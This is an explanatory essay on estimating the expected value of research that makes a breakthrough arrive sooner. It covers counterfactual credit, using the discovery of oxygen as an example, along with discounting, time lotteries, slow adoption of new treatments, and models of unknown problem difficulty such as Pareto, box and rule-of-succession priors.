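# The expected value of research that makes a breakthrough arrive sooner

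## What does a research project change if the breakthrough would come anyway?

A common way to estimate a research project's value in advance is to multiply the value of the hoped-for breakthrough by the project's chance of making it. This ignores that if one group fails to solve a problem, or never works on it, another group can usually still try. In such cases, the project affects when the breakthrough comes much more than whether it comes. Its value then depends on how many years sooner the breakthrough comes and what having it for those years is worth.

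The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated oxygen in 1771 or 1772, and the English minister and chemist Joseph Priestley isolated it independently on 1 August 1774, according to Frostburg State University's *When did Antoine Lavoisier discover oxygen?*. The discovery was very important for chemistry and medicine, but Priestley would still have made it by August 1774 if Scheele had never lived. On this reckoning, Scheele's work brought the discovery forward by about two years.

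Even two years overstates the effect of Scheele's work, since he did not publish until 1777. Marshall and Marshall's *Joseph Priestley* dates the first public announcement to 23 March 1775, when the Royal Society in London heard a letter about Priestley's new "air". A chemist who depended on published work therefore gained nothing from Scheele's head start. If anyone brought oxygen to the wider public sooner, it was Priestley, whose announcement came about two years before Scheele's book. Even he may have sped up the discovery by less than that. In October 1774 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier received a letter from Scheele describing how to make the gas, and he might have identified oxygen without Priestley's help.

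The episode also shows that a breakthrough's arrival date can be unclear. The pharmacist Pierre Bayen collected oxygen in April 1774 but did not examine it further. Priestley at first took it for nitrous oxide, as Marshall and Marshall recount. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, quoted in NYU lecture slides on this case, held that a discovery means recognizing "both that something is and what it is". Anyone counting the years a project saved must first decide whether to date the breakthrough by isolation, publication or a correct explanation, and for oxygen that choice changes who deserves credit for the two years.

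### Arrival dates and their distribution

Historians can look up the dates of oxygen's discovery, but the arrival date for an unsolved problem, the date on which someone makes the breakthrough, is unknown, so the calculation has to treat it as random. The arrival distribution gives, for each future date, the probability that someone has made the breakthrough by then. This probability never falls over time, and it levels off at the eventual probability, the chance that the breakthrough ever comes. The eventual probability may be well below 100%, because some problems have no solution and people give up on others.

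Valuing a project takes two of these distributions. F0 is the distribution without the project, and F1 is the distribution with it. F0 is the counterfactual, so it includes what others would have done. The proper comparison keeps rivals and successors in place and allows for how others would react to the project's absence, since a rival may enter a field that looks empty, and a funder may ignore a field that nobody has yet shown to be promising. Assuming that nobody would work on the problem makes F0 too low. The advance is the number of years by which the project brings the arrival date forward.

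Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects on the same hard problem. One is an archive that would preserve samples and data so that researchers could return to the problem if the field collapsed. The other is a laboratory that would put an additional team to work now. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Probability that someone has made the breakthrough | Neither project | With the archive | With the laboratory |
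|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Within 40 years | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Ever | 80% | 85% | 80% |

The archive raises the eventual probability of a breakthrough from 80% to 85% but makes no difference for the first forty years. The laboratory makes the breakthrough likely to come earlier, without changing the eventual probability. A funder who asks only whether a project makes an eventual breakthrough more likely would score the laboratory at zero, even though it raises the chance of a breakthrough within twenty years from 30% to 45%.

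The same table gives the laboratory's advance. Without the laboratory, the probability of a breakthrough reaches 30% in year 20. With the laboratory, it reaches 30% in year 14, six years sooner, if the probability rises evenly between the rows. It reaches 60% in year 32 instead of year 40, eight years sooner. A single figure for a project's advance is therefore a simplification, because a project can save more years if the problem turns out to be hard than if it turns out to be easy, or the reverse.

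Comparing F1 with F0 date by date shows a project's effect more reliably than comparing two average arrival dates. With the laboratory, the gap between F1 and F0 opens early and eventually closes, while with the archive it opens late and stays open. An average arrival date can't be calculated over all cases, because in a fifth of them the breakthrough never comes. Averaging only the cases in which it does come helps with the laboratory but can mislead about the archive. The archive delays nothing, but all the successes it adds come late, so they can push the average date back.

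### Two errors of credit

Crediting a project with the whole value of a breakthrough overstates its contribution if someone else would have made the breakthrough later. For example, a breakthrough might have a benefit stream (the benefit it produces each year once someone has made it) of one unit a year until 2100. One team will make it in 2038, and a rival team would otherwise have made it in 2040. Full credit gives the first team 62 units, but the world would have had 60 without that team, so the team contributes two. Full credit also counts the same value more than once when several people are credited with a discovery. If Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier each receive the entire value of discovering oxygen, the total is three times the discovery's actual value.

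This error tends to be largest for famous problems. The more obviously important a question is, the more people are likely to be working on it, and the shorter the lead any one of them can hope for. One project's contribution can therefore be modest even when the breakthrough is very valuable.

The opposite error is to give a project no value because somebody else would have succeeded later. This discards even the two units. They may be small beside 62, but having a major medical treatment a year sooner matters a great deal to those who would have died waiting for it. "Later" could also mean anything from three weeks to several generations.

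The argument from replaceability becomes absurd when it is applied to every team at once. If the example also had a third team, which would succeed in 2060, the world would lose two units without the 2038 team and nothing without the 2040 team, because the 2038 team would get there first. If both were missing, it would lose 22. A funder who closed both because each looked nearly dispensable on its own would therefore delay the breakthrough by 22 years. The contributions of single projects need not add up to the contribution of a field, so the counterfactual should leave out whatever the decision is about, whether that is one laboratory or a whole programme.

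Zero can still be the right answer in some cases. Scheele added almost nothing to what the public knew about oxygen, but we conclude this from the dates, because the fact that someone else would have succeeded isn't enough to establish it.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Much of the explicit discussion goes back to 2014. That September, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) drew attention to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had repeated a colleague's unkind joke about winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Haggstrom defended the thought behind the joke. On his reading, Bostrom claims that the value of discovering a result lies in how much earlier people have it, which is different from the value of the result itself. Bostrom is not calling the medalists' theorems unimportant, and he meant the claim to apply to other disciplines too.

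Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, turned the idea into a method. He gave a talk on it in July 2014, followed by a series of essays on "problems of unknown difficulty". His examples include an economical fusion reactor and the Goldbach conjecture, an old unproved statement about prime numbers. Nobody can estimate the cost of solving such problems even to within a factor of ten, unlike the cost of giving every child a laptop. People also need to solve each one only once. In the first essay, he assumes that research on each problem produces no solution until total effort reaches a threshold, at which point it produces a complete one.

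The threshold explains why extra work often makes a breakthrough arrive sooner. If other groups keep adding effort, the total will eventually cross the threshold. A new project makes that happen earlier by doing work the others would otherwise have to do themselves. This holds only if effort accumulates, so that one group can build on another's work. Two teams that secretly repeat the same work do not bring the crossing forward in this way.

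*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) starts from the observation that the solution to a problem usually keeps producing benefits for as long as people use it. A fair estimate must therefore compare doing the work today with what would happen otherwise, which is usually that somebody does it later. Cotton-Barratt also counts the benefit of freeing the money and labor that others would have spent on finishing the problem for use elsewhere. His model assumes that other funders do not react to the new project. He treats this as a rough approximation, because new work can draw others in or persuade them that the best opportunities have gone.

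In his overview of the series, Cotton-Barratt limits the conclusion to solvable problems. These are likely to be solved eventually, so the main effect of working on them is to make the solution arrive sooner. He later repeated the point in a comment on all-or-nothing problems, where work has value only once somebody solves the problem. Extra effort on these, he wrote, often brings forward a solution that would have come anyway. The main exception he allowed was a problem whose solution people need by a particular time.

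Emanuele Ascani (2019), in *How to evaluate neglectedness and tractability of aging research*, applies similar reasoning to medicine. His goal is longevity escape velocity, the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least one year per year. He observes that the hardest problems in the field are often the ones that fewest people work on. If the goal depends on solving them, working on them now can bring it forward the most, because others would otherwise solve them much later and the goal can't be reached until they do. But solving a neglected problem early doesn't change the date if another necessary problem would take even longer.

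### When "ever" is the right question

For some problems, the probability of eventually finding a solution is still the quantity to look at. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a cipher that protects a single message, where nobody expects to use the code-breaking technique again. Solving such a problem earlier doesn't provide a longer stream of benefits, and he recommends a simpler model for these cases.

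Other problems may be abandoned for good. The last samples may decay, or the last person who knows a method may die without teaching it. A project that preserves such materials or knowledge until work resumes raises the eventual probability of a breakthrough, as the archive does in the table. The possible increase depends on why that probability is below 100%. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the problem has a solution at all. An eventual probability of 80% then means that researchers persist long enough in about 89% of the soluble cases, and the archive raises this to about 94%. If the chance that a solution exists is only 80%, the same eventual probability means that researchers will find the solution whenever there is one. A project could then only make the breakthrough arrive sooner.

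The clearest case is a problem that only one group would ever attempt. F0 then stays at zero forever, and a project that succeeds deserves full credit for the breakthrough, which would be an error in other cases. Having only one funder is not quite enough to create this situation, because that funder may otherwise pay for the research later. Cotton-Barratt's analysis of a sole funder, for example, compares spending money on research today with holding it for a year and spending it then. The project affects whether the breakthrough ever happens, and not just when, if the funder would otherwise abandon the problem and nobody else would step in.

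It is fairly easy to find out that nobody is working on a problem now, but claiming that nobody ever will is a strong prediction about every later generation of researchers, with better instruments and different interests. Suppose a problem lies untouched for fifty years and a new group then solves it. A project that solved it at the start of those fifty years would have brought the solution forward by decades, but would have had little or no effect on the probability that the problem was eventually solved.

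## How is an earlier arrival turned into an expected value?

Take a single future year, t. If someone has made the breakthrough by then, people receive a benefit b(t) in that year, and if nobody has, they receive nothing. Without the project, the probability that someone has made it is F0(t), so the expected benefit for the year is b(t) × F0(t). With the project, it is b(t) × F1(t). The difference is what the project adds in year t, and the total over all years is its expected gain:

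Expected gain = the sum over all future years t of b(t) × [F1(t) − F0(t)]

A breakthrough that exists in 2040 will normally still exist in 2041, so the years are not independent. Their expected values can still be added, because adding expected values does not require independence.

If the annual benefit is constant, the expected gain is that benefit multiplied by the area between two curves, which show the probability that the breakthrough has arrived by each date with and without the research. A gap of 15 percentage points that lasts ten years is worth as much as having the breakthrough for certain for an extra year and a half.

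The formula leaves out the project's cost and treats F0 and F1 as known, although in practice somebody has to model both. It also assumes, as Cotton-Barratt does in his own model, that a solution's value in a given year does not depend on how long people have already had it. This assumption fails for a drug that takes twenty years to reach most patients.

### When the area equals an average advance

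If the breakthrough is certain to come eventually, the area between the curves is the expected advance, or the average number of years by which the project brings the breakthrough forward. A year adds to the wait only if the breakthrough is still missing, so the expected wait is the sum over future years of the probability that nobody has made it yet. That probability is 1 − F0(t) without the project and 1 − F1(t) with it. Subtracting the expected wait with the project from the expected wait without it leaves the sum of F1(t) − F0(t), which is the area. With a constant annual benefit and no discounting, the expected gain is therefore the annual benefit multiplied by the expected advance.

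Ascani estimates the value of aging research this way. He takes the expected number of years by which a project brings longevity escape velocity forward and multiplies it by 36.5 million, his figure for annual deaths from aging. He then multiplies by 1,000 QALYs for each death avoided, because he assumes that people who no longer aged would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. On these figures, an expected advance of one day is worth 100 million QALYs.

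This shortcut fails if the breakthrough may never come, since the expected wait is then infinite with or without the project. The area can still be finite, because the gap between the curves may close even though neither curve reaches 100%. Ascani avoids the problem by averaging the advance itself over all cases, counting it as zero where longevity escape velocity never arrives. This works if the project doesn't affect whether longevity escape velocity ever arrives.

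### A worked example

Suppose a breakthrough can arrive in 10, 30 or 60 years, or never. Without a certain project, the probabilities are 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. With it, they are 30%, 35%, 25% and 10%. The numbers are invented, and the benefit is the same in every year after arrival.

| | Years 10 to 30 | Years 30 to 60 | After year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of having the breakthrough, without the project | 20% | 60% | 90% |
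| Probability of having the breakthrough, with the project | 30% | 65% | 90% |
| Gap | 10 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Gain in years of benefit | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 0 |
| The same gain, discounted at 3% | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The breakthrough has a 90% chance of eventually arriving with or without the project, but the project still adds an expected 3.5 years of benefit. If the breakthrough would save 10,000 lives a year, the project would save an expected 35,000 lives.

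The project could produce these numbers in more than one way. It might move 10% of cases from year 30 to year 10 and another 5% from year 60 to year 30, which gives 2.0 + 1.5 years. Or it might move 5% of cases from year 60 to year 10 and another 5% from year 30 to year 10, which gives 2.5 + 1.0 years. The total is 3.5 years either way, so we can value the project without knowing which cases it speeds up.

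Comparing average dates would give a slightly different answer. If the breakthrough comes at all, it arrives on average in year 35.6 without the project and in year 31.7 with it, a difference of 3.9 years. Multiplying this difference by the 90% chance that the breakthrough ever comes gives the area. This correction works only because that chance is the same with and without the project.

Now suppose the project also leads to success in a few cases that would have failed, so that the probability of arrival in year 60 rises from 25% to 27% and the probability of "never" falls from 10% to 8%. This makes the project better, but, as with the archive, the added late successes push the average arrival date back, in this case to year 32.3. The apparent advance shrinks from 3.9 years to 3.3.

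The gain from this improved project has two parts. The "soon" part comes from cases in which someone would have made the breakthrough anyway, and it is still 3.5 years of benefit. The "ever" part comes from cases in which nobody would have made it, and it is a 2% chance of having the breakthrough from year 60 onward. If the benefits last until year 200, the "ever" part is 0.02 × 140, or 2.8 years. If they last until year 235, the two parts are equal. If they last forever, the "ever" part is infinite without discounting, however small the change in the eventual probability. The "soon" part stays the same however long the benefits last, provided they last at least until year 60.

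How the gain divides between the two parts depends on when the rescued cases are assumed to arrive, but the total does not. If they arrive in year 10, and correspondingly fewer of the other cases move up to that year, the "ever" part rises to 3.8 years and the "soon" part falls to 2.5. The total stays at 6.3 years for benefits that last until year 200. The curves F0 and F1 don't show when the rescued cases arrive, so anyone who reports the two parts separately has to explain how the project rescues those cases.

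### Discounting

The calculation so far counts a year of benefit equally whenever it comes. Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, compounded continuously, a benefit in 10 years counts 74% as much as the same benefit today, a benefit in 30 years 41%, and a benefit in 60 years 17%.

At this discount rate, the twenty years between year 10 and year 30 in the first version of the example count as 11.1 present years of benefit, and the next thirty years count as 8.0. Multiplied by the gaps of 10 and 5 percentage points, they give 1.1 and 0.4. The project's gain therefore falls from 3.5 years of benefit to about 1.5, even if the benefits never end. The value of the "ever" part of the improved project falls much further. A 2% chance of an endless stream of benefits starting in year 60 was worth infinitely many years of benefit without discounting, but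 is worth only 0.11 at this rate. Whether "soon" or "ever" matters more therefore often depends on the discount rate and how long the benefits last.

Growth in the annual benefit counteracts discounting. If the benefit grows by 3% a year, the same as the discount rate, the two cancel and the gain is 3.5 times today's annual benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes this cancellation in his simplest model. He finds it plausible for discoveries that raise the whole economy's output proportionally, because their value grows with the economy. It is harder to justify for a treatment with a constant number of patients.

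Discounting also makes the value of a one-year speedup depend on when the breakthrough would otherwise arrive. At a 3% discount rate, bringing it forward from year 60 to year 59 is worth less than a quarter as much as bringing it forward from year 10 to year 9. Ascani writes that none of the three factors in his estimate depends on how soon longevity escape velocity will arrive, and that an evaluator can therefore ignore the debate about its date. That holds if nobody discounts and annual deaths stay constant.

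### When the discount rate can change the verdict

In the example, discounting makes the project less valuable but can't make it harmful, because F1 is never below F0. Economists call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance. It means we can know the direction of the effect without agreeing on how to value time.

The proof needs only the area formula, with b(t) replaced by the loss from waiting through year t. For anyone who prefers the breakthrough sooner, this loss is never negative, whatever their discount rate and even if the losses follow no regular pattern. If F1(t) − F0(t) is never negative either, the sum can't be negative. The conclusion therefore holds for everyone who prefers the breakthrough sooner, including people who dislike uncertainty about dates, but not for cases in which an earlier breakthrough would do harm.

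*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) uses the same ordering in a model of competing research teams. It measures a project by its speed, the inverse of its development time, and treats one project as faster than another if its distribution of speeds dominates in this sense. Because the ordering compares probabilities, a project that dominates can still take longer than the alternative would have taken. It can also cost more than it is worth.

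Extra work that others can build on will usually satisfy the condition, but a project that draws researchers away from other work may not. Suppose a new program leads much of a field to leave a slow, reliable approach for a quick one that often fails. It raises the probability of a breakthrough by year 10 from 20% to 30%, lowers the probability by year 30 from 60% to 50%, and leaves the probability by year 60 at 90%. The curves now cross, because the program raises the probability by 10 points for twenty years and then lowers it by 10 points for thirty. Without discounting, the world loses one expected year of benefit. At a 3% discount rate, the early gain is worth 1.1 years and the later loss 0.8, for a net gain of 0.3 years.

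The program's expected value changes sign at a discount rate of about 1.6%. Two funders who agree on every probability in the example can therefore still disagree about whether the program does any good, if one uses a higher rate and the other a lower one. More research into the arrival dates would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how to value time.

### Uncertain dates and time lotteries

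Crossing curves also appear when two projects have the same average arrival date but one date is more uncertain. Suppose one breakthrough will certainly arrive in 30 years, while another has an even chance of arriving in 10 years or in 50. Without discounting, they are equally good. With continuous discounting at 3% a year, the certain date has a discount factor of 0.41, while the two uncertain dates have factors of 0.74 and 0.22, which average 0.48. At that rate, the uncertain breakthrough is as good as one that is sure to arrive in about 24 years.

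The difference arises because a discount factor falls steeply at first, then flattens out. Arriving twenty years early raises it by 0.33, while arriving twenty years late lowers it by only 0.18. A curve of this shape is called convex, and its average value over the possible dates is always at least as high as its value at the average date. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time Lotteries* that every discount function in practical use is convex, so the result does not depend on the 3% or on this formula. *Decision Making When Things Are Only a Matter of Time* also derives attitudes to uncertain timing from the shape of the discount function, and extends the net present value rule, the standard test for investments, to payments with uncertain dates.

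A time lottery is a gamble in which the prize is fixed and only the date is random. Under the standard economic model of discounting, people should always prefer the lottery to receiving the same prize for certain on the lottery's average date, but experiments have mostly found that they don't.

DeJarnette and colleagues tested this in a Wharton School laboratory with nearly 200 people, who each made five choices and knew that one of their answers might determine their pay. The first choice was between $15 in two weeks and a gamble with the same average date, which paid $15 in one week with a probability of 75% or in five weeks with a probability of 25%. One group faced delays of up to 12 weeks, the other of up to 5. Only 2.9% of the long-delay group and 9.9% of the short-delay group chose the more uncertain date every time. The published version, *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*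 (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020), reports that "almost all subjects violate this property".

That summary makes the aversion sound stronger than it was, since one cautious choice out of five counts as a violation. Someone who tossed a coin each time would choose the more uncertain date in all five choices only 3.1% of the time. The short-delay group split almost evenly, choosing the less uncertain date 47.9% of the time. The long-delay group chose it 60.6% of the time, which suggests a real aversion. As DeJarnette and colleagues observe, the standard model implies the opposite pattern, because longer delays should make the uncertain option more attractive.

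The stakes were too small to show much about decisions over decades. In the first question, choosing the uncertain date over the certain one gains less than one cent in value, even for someone who discounts at 100% a year. A slight wish to know the payment day would outweigh that gain, whereas in the example of 10 or 50 years the uncertainty raises the value of the breakthrough by nearly a fifth. But a wish to know the day can't explain all the results, because the long-delay group still chose the less uncertain option 69% of the time when both options had random dates.

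Other studies point in the same general direction, but their results differ a good deal. Chesson and Viscusi surveyed 373 business owners and managers about hypothetical choices in 2003, and only about a third were averse to uncertain dates. In *Intertemporal choice under timing risk*, Onay and Öncüler (2007) found a general aversion in three experiments. Participants preferred, for example, a sure delay of 6 months to an even chance of 1 month or 11. Onay and Öncüler attribute this to how people weigh probabilities rather than how they feel about time. In *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, Berman and Kirstein (2021) review this work and note that the aversion did not appear in all three experiments and was especially weak when the dates were very uncertain. They also found that many people in every study preferred the gamble. Other animals are more consistent, and a wide range of species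 choose the uncertain delay when looking for food.

All these experiments gave people the exact probabilities, which nobody has for a research problem. Ikink, Roelofs and Figner (2024) describe an experiment closer to that situation. Some rewards came after an exact delay, such as 15 weeks, and others came at an unspecified time within a range, such as 11 to 19 weeks. On average, participants preferred the exact delays.

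Berman and Kirstein doubt that the standard model is the right benchmark. In their alternative, people maximize the long-run growth of their wealth. Someone who repeats the gamble between 10 and 50 years many times will collect one prize every 30 years on average, the same as with the sure date, so they should be indifferent between the two. A company that starts each research venture when the last one ends may be in roughly this position, and Berman and Kirstein mention research ventures as a case of uncertain timing. The argument carries less weight for a breakthrough that people need to make only once.

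None of this shows that a funder should treat uncertainty about dates as a drawback. Suppose one coin toss decides between $20 today and $10 in a year, and another decides between $10 today and $20 in a year. Most people would presumably choose the first, which pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. DeJarnette and colleagues show that, in a very broad class of models, anyone who ever turns down a time lottery in favor of its average date must violate this preference in some other choice. The published paper describes a way to combine this preference with a dislike of uncertain dates, but it requires giving up part of the usual theory of choice under risk. A funder who discounts in the standard way should accept that spread in arrival dates has some value, but should not expect the public to agree.

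Spread in arrival dates can also be valuable for a reason unrelated to discounting. Suppose a rival team is certain to succeed in year 30. A second team equally certain to succeed then adds nothing. If the second team instead has an even chance of succeeding in year 10 or year 50, it adds an expected ten years of benefit, because an early success brings the breakthrough forward by twenty years and a late one loses nothing, since the rival has already succeeded.

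Dasgupta and Maskin build their model on the fact that society uses only the best research result. They also warn that competition can lead to too much risk. Because teams care who solves the problem and society does not, teams choose riskier projects than society would want when the winner takes nearly all the reward. de Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, reach a similar result for patent races. If the distribution of invention times is symmetric, the market's choice is never safer than the best one for society, and may be riskier.

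### Slow adoption

The formula assumes that a breakthrough produces its full benefit at once, but new treatments and technologies usually take years to spread. Ascani argues that slow adoption does not change the value of making a breakthrough arrive sooner.

In his example, a research project brings longevity escape velocity forward by one year. The therapies reach a quarter of the population in the first year, half in the second, four fifths in the third and everyone in the fourth. The project starts this sequence a year earlier, so each year the therapies reach as many people as they would otherwise have reached a year later.

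| | Share reached without the project | Share reached with the project | Extra share of that year's deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second year | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third year | 1/2 | 4/5 | 3/10 |
| Fourth year | 4/5 | 1 | 1/5 |

The extra shares add up to 1, so the project prevents one year's deaths from aging, just as it would if everyone received the therapies immediately. Ascani puts this total at about 100,000, but that is his figure for a single day, which comes to 36.5 million a year.

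The general proof follows the same steps. The extra benefit in each year is the benefit that would have come a year later, minus the benefit that would have come in that year anyway. In the sum over all years, each intermediate amount is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the last amount, which is the benefit at full adoption, minus the first, which is zero. Ascani repeats the argument with integrals to cover advances of any length. On a graph, a one-year advance slides the rising benefit curve one year to the left. The area between the old and new curves is the final height times one year, whatever the curve's shape.

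This repairs the formula for many realistic cases, but it depends on three conditions (and on the breakthrough remaining useful until adoption is complete). The first is that adoption follows the same course after an earlier breakthrough. Ascani calls this a very solid assumption, but it is open to doubt because an earlier breakthrough may arrive before there are enough factories or trained doctors, or before regulators are ready to judge it. Suppose the therapies start spreading a year earlier but take five years instead of four, reaching another fifth of the population each year. They then reach everyone on the same date as before. The extra shares are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, then zero, and the project prevents about 16 million deaths instead of 36.5 million. If an early success led people to build the factories sooner, the estimate of 36.5 million would instead be too low.

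The proof also assumes a constant annual benefit. If deaths from aging would otherwise rise as the population grows, slow adoption increases the number of deaths that a one-year advance prevents, because more of the gain falls in later years, when more people would have died. With growth of 1% a year, the increase is less than 2% for Ascani's four-year adoption and about 22% if the therapies spread evenly over 40 years.

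Discounting is the third complication, and it has the opposite effect. At a discount rate of 3% a year and with constant deaths, a four-year adoption lowers the value of the advance by about 4% compared with immediate adoption, and a 40-year adoption lowers it by about 41%. If deaths grew at the discount rate, the two effects would cancel and Ascani's result would hold again. An evaluator can usually ignore both effects for a technology that spreads within a few years, but leaving out the adoption curve can be a serious mistake for one that takes a generation to spread.

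The speed of adoption still matters even where the proof holds exactly. In Ascani's example, three quarters of the population go without the therapies in the first year, half in the second and a fifth in the third. These shares add up to 1.45 years' worth of deaths, or about 53 million. A policy that made adoption immediate would therefore save more lives than research that made the breakthrough arrive a year sooner.

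## How can the arrival date of something never done before be modelled?

The formula for expected gain needs an arrival distribution, but a breakthrough that nobody has made has no past arrival dates to learn from. One way forward is to split the question into difficulty, the total research effort needed to make the breakthrough, and research speed, the amount of effective effort that people put into the problem each year. The breakthrough comes when accumulated effort reaches the difficulty, so:

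F0(t) = the probability that the difficulty is no greater than the total effort made by year t

Suppose a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work without success. Its members think there is a 20% chance that a total of 2,000 researcher-years will be enough and a 40% chance that 5,000 will. With 100 researchers, the field reaches these totals in 10 and 40 years, so F0 is 20% in year 10 and 40% in year 40. Doubling the number of researchers to 200 halves these times to 5 and 20 years, without changing the members' beliefs about how much work is needed.

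The split is useful because different evidence bears on each part. An evaluator can roughly forecast effort from budgets and staff numbers, but difficulty stays unknown until someone succeeds. A project that only adds effort doesn't change the difficulty, so the evaluator can use the same belief about difficulty for F0 and F1. The fixed threshold is a simplification, since researchers differ in ability and some get lucky. Cotton-Barratt expects that allowing for this would not change the results much.

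### Two models of difficulty

Cotton-Barratt roughly counts a problem as one of unknown difficulty if, whatever amount of effort X you pick, you are no more than 30% confident that solving it would take between X and 10X.

His first model starts from complete ignorance of scale. A person in that position should hold the same belief whether they count effort in hours or in decades, and only a power law meets this requirement. Once people have spent an effort z without success, the belief becomes a Pareto distribution:

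Probability that the difficulty exceeds x = (z/x)^α, for any x above z

The next unit of effort then has a chance of about α/z of solving the problem, where a lower α means the problem is likely to be harder. If α is 1, doubling the total effort has a 50% chance of success, and if α is 0.15, it has a 10% chance. The 30% test, applied to the range just above z, rules out values of α much above 0.15.

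The theory does not determine the value of α. Cotton-Barratt hopes to estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. Such a sample would leave out unsolved problems, many of which are presumably hard, so it would tend to make the estimate of α too high.

His other model, the "box", avoids α by assuming an upper limit y. Between the limits, every doubling of total effort is equally likely to be the one that brings success. After an effort z has failed, the model discards all difficulties below z and spreads the whole probability over the range from z to y. The chance of success from the next unit of effort is then:

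1 / (z × ln(y/z))

This is the Pareto result with 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. If the upper limit, y, is 10,000 times the effort so far, z, the chance is 0.109/z. With 1,000 researcher-years already spent, one more has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of solving the problem. A tenfold error in y matters little, since raising it to 100,000 times z lowers the chance only to 0.087/z. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people can judge the width of such a range more easily than they can judge α.

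Both models give some chance of success from the next unit of effort, which is often clearly wrong. Nobody thinks that another $100 spent on fusion today will produce a working reactor today. Cotton-Barratt replies that this early period, when success isn't yet possible, has little effect on the counterfactual value of the work, because early work can still spare others from doing it later. The Pareto model also implies that the problem is certainly solvable, which needs a separate correction.

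The box fails more seriously when people know something definite about one part of the work. Suppose a discovery of unknown difficulty, anywhere from 10 to 10,000 units, must be followed by a routine testing stage of 1,000 units. The discovery has a two-thirds chance of taking less than 1,000 units, so the whole task has a two-thirds chance of taking between 1,010 and 2,000. A box drawn from 1,010 to 11,000 would put that chance at only 29%, and so would badly understate how likely the second thousand units of work are to complete the task.

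A known but slow method causes the reverse problem. If exhaustive search is sure to succeed after 100,000 units, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker method exists. Someone who thought a quicker method might take anywhere from 100 to 10 million units would assign a 60% chance to success before 100,000 units and the other 40% to success at exactly 100,000. The box describes the chances before 100,000 units well but omits the spike at that point.

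### From effort to calendar dates

In the box model, each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success. If total effort grows by a constant percentage a year, each doubling takes the same number of years, so success is equally likely in every year until total effort reaches the upper limit.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times today's level, and this chance is spread evenly over the logarithm of effort. If total effort grows 5% a year, it rises by a factor of 2.65 in 20 years. That is 21% of the distance to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success within 20 years is 21% of 50%, or about 11%. At 10% growth, the chance is about 21%. Total effort takes 94 years to reach 100 times today's level at 5% growth and 48 years at 10%, and the chance of success by then is 50% in both cases.

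This calculation doesn't depend on the chance of success beyond 100 times today's effort, where the problem could be much harder or even impossible, but longer forecasts do. The table compares two beliefs that both give a 50% chance of success by 100 times today's effort, assuming total effort grows at 5% a year. One is a box with an upper limit of 10,000 times today's effort, and the other is a Pareto distribution with α = 0.15.

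| Chance of success | Box | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 11% | 14% |
| Within 50 years | 26% | 31% |
| Within 94 years | 50% | 50% |
| Within 150 years | 79% | 67% |

The two models' probabilities differ by only a few percentage points over the first century, so the choice of model matters less than the growth rate. Raising the growth rate from 5% to 10% nearly doubles the chance of a breakthrough within 20 years in either model.

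If a field's yearly effort doesn't grow, its chance of success in a given period falls over time. A field that has worked at a constant rate for 20 years needs another 20 to double its total effort, then 40 more to double it again. With the same box, it has a 7.5% chance of success in the next 20 years and a 4.4% chance in the 20 after that.

### Hazard rates and rules of succession

Another approach models the hazard rate directly instead of difficulty. The hazard rate is the chance that the breakthrough comes in the next year, given that it has not come yet. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant. At 1% a year, the chance of success is 18% within 20 years and 63% within 100.

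A constant hazard suits a search with a known success rate, such as testing random compounds when about one in a thousand is known to work. It suits research on an unfamiliar problem less well, because the forecast stays the same however long the research has failed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that an annual chance of 1 in 300 may be a reasonable belief at the start, but not after 10,000 years of failed effort.

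Laplace's rule of succession lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). A field that has failed for 64 years would have a 1 in 66 chance next year and a 20% chance over the next 16 years.

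Before any work has begun, this rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, rising to 99% if we count months instead of years. The same mistaken starting point underlies the common guess that something which has lasted for Y years will last for about another Y. Davidson's counterexample is a month-old building, which nobody expects to come down next month.

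He therefore replaces Laplace's rule with a more general one:

Chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (γ + n/v)

Here 1/γ is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how firmly one holds the initial belief. Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2 and v is 1. As v becomes very large, failures stop affecting the estimate and the hazard becomes constant.

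If the first-trial chance is 1 in 100 and v is 1, fifty failures lower the annual chance to 1 in 150. If v is 0.1, they lower it to 1 in 600, and if v is 10, only to 1 in 105. Davidson considers the drop to 1 in 600 too large and the drop to 1 in 105 too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, a first-trial chance of 1 in N also means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

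After enough failures, this rule closely matches a Pareto distribution with α equal to v, but the two differ in the early years. If the Pareto model measures effort in years of work, it gives the same chance of success in the year after one failed year as in the 30 years after 30 failed ones. A low first-trial chance removes this oddity because it reflects people's knowledge, before they start, that the problem will probably be hard.

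Much then depends on the first-trial chance. Davidson estimates it from broad classes of comparable achievements, including a list of 11 major scientific and technological projects with a median completion time of 75 years. He calls all these arguments fairly weak, and the list has the same bias toward problems that people solved. He leaves testing the method on predictions made in 1920 to future work, so its accuracy remains unproven.

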